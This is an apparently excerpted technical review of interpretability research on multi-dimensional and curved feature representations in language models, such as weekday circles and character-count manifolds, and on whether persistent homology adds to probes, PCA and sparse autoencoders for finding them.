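In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is 1 the other has to be 0.

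Their search had three steps:

1. Group the SAE's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Reconstruct each activation using only the directions in one group.
3. Plot the reconstructions with PCA, or score them automatically for irreducibility.

Engels and colleagues grouped directions, in the simplest version, by linking those whose similarity exceeded a threshold and taking the connected components, which is equivalent to computing H0 at that one threshold. They also used another clustering method. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the group for weekdays ranked 9th for irreducibility, the one for years of the 20th century ranked 15th, and the one for months ranked 28th. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues could not say why they found so few other interpretable examples.

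The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the group was active. The full shape is closer to a cone, with weak activations near the tip. A filled cone has no hole, so a barcode of these reconstructions might not show a circle that is obvious in the plot. Rescaling every vector to length one would restore the hole, but as with convolutional filters, it can also create a ring that wasn't in the original data.

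### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues then asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as it would get by guessing, although it also has the circles.

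To change the day in a prompt, they trained a linear probe to predict the sine and cosine of the day's position from the top five principal components. They moved the activation to another day's point in the probe's plane and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

The plane from the SAE also worked. Engels and colleagues measured success by the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so lower is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the difference was −2.58 with the supervised probe and −2.01 with the SAE plane. But the SAE had found a more robust version of the circle. When they applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the SAE plane still reached −2.32, while the probe had almost no effect (0.03).

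These interventions show that the plane encodes which day it is. They are weaker evidence about the loop, because swapping one day for another would work with any seven distinct points.

### Rotation or ordinary addition?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle of days or months. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February.

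The clearest evidence comes from copying part of a layer 18 activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. The model then output the sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never output a month. Linear probes trained on addition found circles at this layer with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, and steering along them changed the answers to calendar questions. The circle for the resulting day or month did not reliably appear at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

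The model's mistakes fit this account. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it made most of its errors on questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as which month is two months after December. On a circle, that step should be no harder than any other.

Engels and colleagues changed the day that goes into the calculation, so their results are compatible with this. But the circle's causal role is narrower than it looked. A barcode would not have distinguished the two algorithms, which differ in period, because a circle of period 10 and a circle of period 12 each give one long H1 bar.

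### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make the best case that the shape of activations affects behavior. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Straight lines made probability jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes shift to unrelated words.

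They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities. The table gives the correlation between distances along that curve and two kinds of distance between activations.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Letters and ages lie on open curves, and ages show the largest improvement. The advantage therefore comes from following a curve's bend, whether or not the curve closes into a loop. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a continuous quantity, a model's estimate of a distribution's mean.

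### A ring or seven separate points?

Fitting a smooth curve through the seven weekday averages assumes that the points between them are meaningful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this assumption in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. When they steered around the ring at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, produced the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues had seen.

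Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between adjacent days on the ring. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday toward the neighboring day, which suggested that the model represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

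When a prompt was evenly split between two days, the activation moved toward the center of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days, rather than landing in the gap between them.

Seven separate points have β0 = 7 and β1 = 0, whereas a ring has β0 = 1 and β1 = 1. The barcode of the seven days matches the separate points at scales below 0.87 and the ring at scales above it. If activations filled the ring, the H0 bars would all be short, so six long ones are a sign of gaps. A histogram of the angles would also show the gaps.

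Natural text makes the barcode harder to use. In excerpts from web pages, activations for a single weekday had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and many would land inside the ring and fill its hole. Gupta and colleagues found that most of this spread came from context shifting the activations for all seven days together. They put each day into every excerpt and subtracted each excerpt's average activation, which reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius and revealed seven clusters. This correction requires knowing beforehand that the loop represents weekdays.

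The evidence for separate states is not conclusive. Part of the step pattern came from the model's scores for weekday words, and the pattern weakened but did not disappear when the team excluded those scores. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, so continuous ones such as color or temperature might behave differently.

### A curve that no barcode would single out

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of a model using a curved representation. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

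After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, even though the count does not lie along one direction. Ten dictionary features each responded to a different range of counts, and the average activations for counts of 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in those averages.

The bends can keep the counts apart at similar distances from the origin. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range. A later layer can also rotate the curve. Some attention heads do this to line up the current count with a slightly larger line width, so they respond when the line of text is nearly full.

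Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace containing it mainly hurt predictions of line breaks, and replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

The analysis did not use persistent homology, which would have suited it poorly. An open curve has β0 = 1 and β1 = 0, the same as a straight segment, so its topology does not capture the bends that the attention heads use. A barcode might even show a false loop where the curve comes back close to itself.

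The team had first tried probes and interventions without the dictionary and made little progress, because they were probing for the wrong quantities. Computing a barcode would not have required guessing which quantities to look for, but here the sparse dictionary solved the problem.

### Why topology and geometry come apart

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain why such shapes might arise. They assume that each value of a concept has its own direction in activation space, and that the map from values to directions and its inverse are both continuous. The representation then has the same topology as the concept. A cycle of hues gives a loop, a range of years gives an open curve, and seven discrete values give seven points.

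The activations follow a curve because later layers apply linear maps to them. If a model stores only x, a linear map can recover x but not x². If the model also stores x² and x³ in other dimensions, a linear map can compute any cubic function of x, and the activations trace a curve through those dimensions as x changes.

A second assumption concerns distance. If the cosine similarity between nearby values is a function g of their squared distance, then

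length along the representation = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the concept.

On a unit circle, for example, the cosine similarity of two points a small angle d apart is about 1 − d²/2. This gives g′(0) = −1/2, and the two lengths are equal.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years that Engels's team had found in GPT-2. The years were in nearly perfect order along the curve, but their spacing matched log(2019 − year) rather than the calendar, with a correlation of 0.99 between distances. GPT-2 was released in 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They note that the two scales "cannot be distinguished on purely topological criteria", so the more interesting finding, the spacing, is geometric.

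### How sparse autoencoders break up a manifold

SAEs often don't represent manifolds cleanly, which leaves structure for topology to find. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs four directions, two opposite ones along each axis, to reconstruct a flat circle from perpendicular axes. A point at 45 degrees then uses two coefficients of 0.71, giving a penalty of 1.41 if the penalty is their sum. With a direction pointing straight at the point, the penalty would be only 1. Training with this penalty therefore favors extra directions that each cover a short arc.

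Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle and found that dozens of directions could tile it before the loss stopped improving. Common manifolds might therefore use up directions that could have represented rarer features.

In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with n directions falls as n^(−β). When β is smaller than α, an SAE with N directions discovers a number of features proportional to

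N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, making the SAE 100 times larger yields only about 29 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs are in this regime. Reassuringly, extra directions soon stopped helping when they let the distance from the center vary, as it does in the weekday cones.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and added directions one at a time to see how many each manifold needed. Ideally, a small fixed group of directions would span each manifold, but the reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies.

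Bhalla and colleagues use the term "dilution" for when an SAE spreads a manifold over many partly redundant features. When the manifold represented years, some features responded to the last digit and others carried information about the decade. Together the features preserve the timeline, but it would be hard to recognize by inspecting them one at a time. The remaining tasks are to find the features that belong together and work out what shape they form, and topology might help with both.

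### Mapper graphs of SAE features

*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a variant of Mapper to SAE features from GPT-2 small, because raw activations had given limited insight. It compares the features by cosine similarity. Each node in the resulting graph is a group of features, labeled with the words that most often activate them.

One part of the graph is a chain of three nodes, which the post describes as progressively more explicit kinds of relationship. The labels run from "attributed to" and "associated with", through "connect" and "belong", to "according to" and "listening to". A simpler reading is that nearly all of these words go with "to" or "with". The post doesn't test either interpretation or compare the graph with ordinary clustering on the same similarities.

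A second graph, built from the SAE's directions themselves, gave a more promising result. It contained a large group of features that respond to the previous token, and seeing them together made it easier to notice that most of their automatic explanations were misleading. Other researchers had already found such features in SAEs trained on attention layers, and a list of each feature's nearest neighbors might also have revealed the group. Mapper is useful here for browsing a large dictionary, but this result is weak evidence that it finds structure other methods miss.

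### Searching for shapes without labels

Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to +1 when feature i is active and −1 otherwise, then fit a model from physics, the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active in general, and Jᵢⱼ for the direct relationship between features i and j. Features that jointly span a manifold tend to be active together, which makes J positive, while features that cover separate parts of it exclude each other, which makes J strongly negative. A large absolute value of J therefore suggests that two features belong to the same manifold.

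In a test on nine features, three each for colors, days and temperatures, these couplings clearly separated the three groups, and cosine similarity did not. The test was very small, and cosine similarity did find the weekday circle for Engels's team. But the search also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, related to uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. This finding meets the standard for discovery without labels, and the grouping step uses no homology.

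Researchers could then use homology to check the shape of each group. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) presents CIRCOL, a method that goes further and tests what a loop represents. It uses persistent cohomology, which is closely related to persistent homology and can assign an angle to every point around a loop. CIRCOL compares the loop with a list of candidate angles.

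CIRCOL goes around the loop once and adds up the small changes in a candidate angle. For weekdays in calendar order, the changes add up to 360 degrees. If the order were Monday, Wednesday, Friday and so on, they would add up to 720, so the total reveals a scrambled order that a barcode doesn't show. A candidate whose changes add up to zero doesn't explain the loop. CIRCOL also flags any loop that no candidate explains, which neither a probe nor a PCA plot does automatically. But it needs a strong H1 signal, and the computation limits the size of the point cloud.

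The strongest case for topology is a loop that bends through many dimensions and has no known label. Suppose a model represents an angle θ as

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ).

All six coordinates have the same variance, so PCA won't necessarily put the simple circle first. It could equally plot sin 2θ against sin 3θ, a closed curve that crosses itself seven times. The barcode of a dense sample has a single H1 bar, which lasts from near zero to at least 2.4, while the largest distance between any two points is about 3. The rippled curves that Gurnee and colleagues found make this kind of bending plausible in real models. A sine-and-cosine probe would recover θ perfectly, but building one requires already knowing what θ is.

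The strongest argument against using topology is that a barcode needs a clean point cloud, and the methods that clean the cloud usually reveal its shape too. Noise across thousands of coordinates can hide a loop, so one first has to isolate the few relevant dimensions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) does this with a linear map trained on labeled values of a concept. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) averages the activations for each value and applies PCA to them. After either step, a plot is often enough to see the shape. Averaging can also make a representation look more continuous than it is, as with the weekdays, and a barcode computed from the same averages would have the same problem.

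An experiment could decide between these positions. It would take the feature groups from an unlabeled search, look for loops that stand out compared with those in Gaussian clouds of the same covariance, and keep the loops that are not visible in the leading components. Steering activations around each loop from an early layer would then show whether the model uses the loop and whether positions between the observed points are meaningful.
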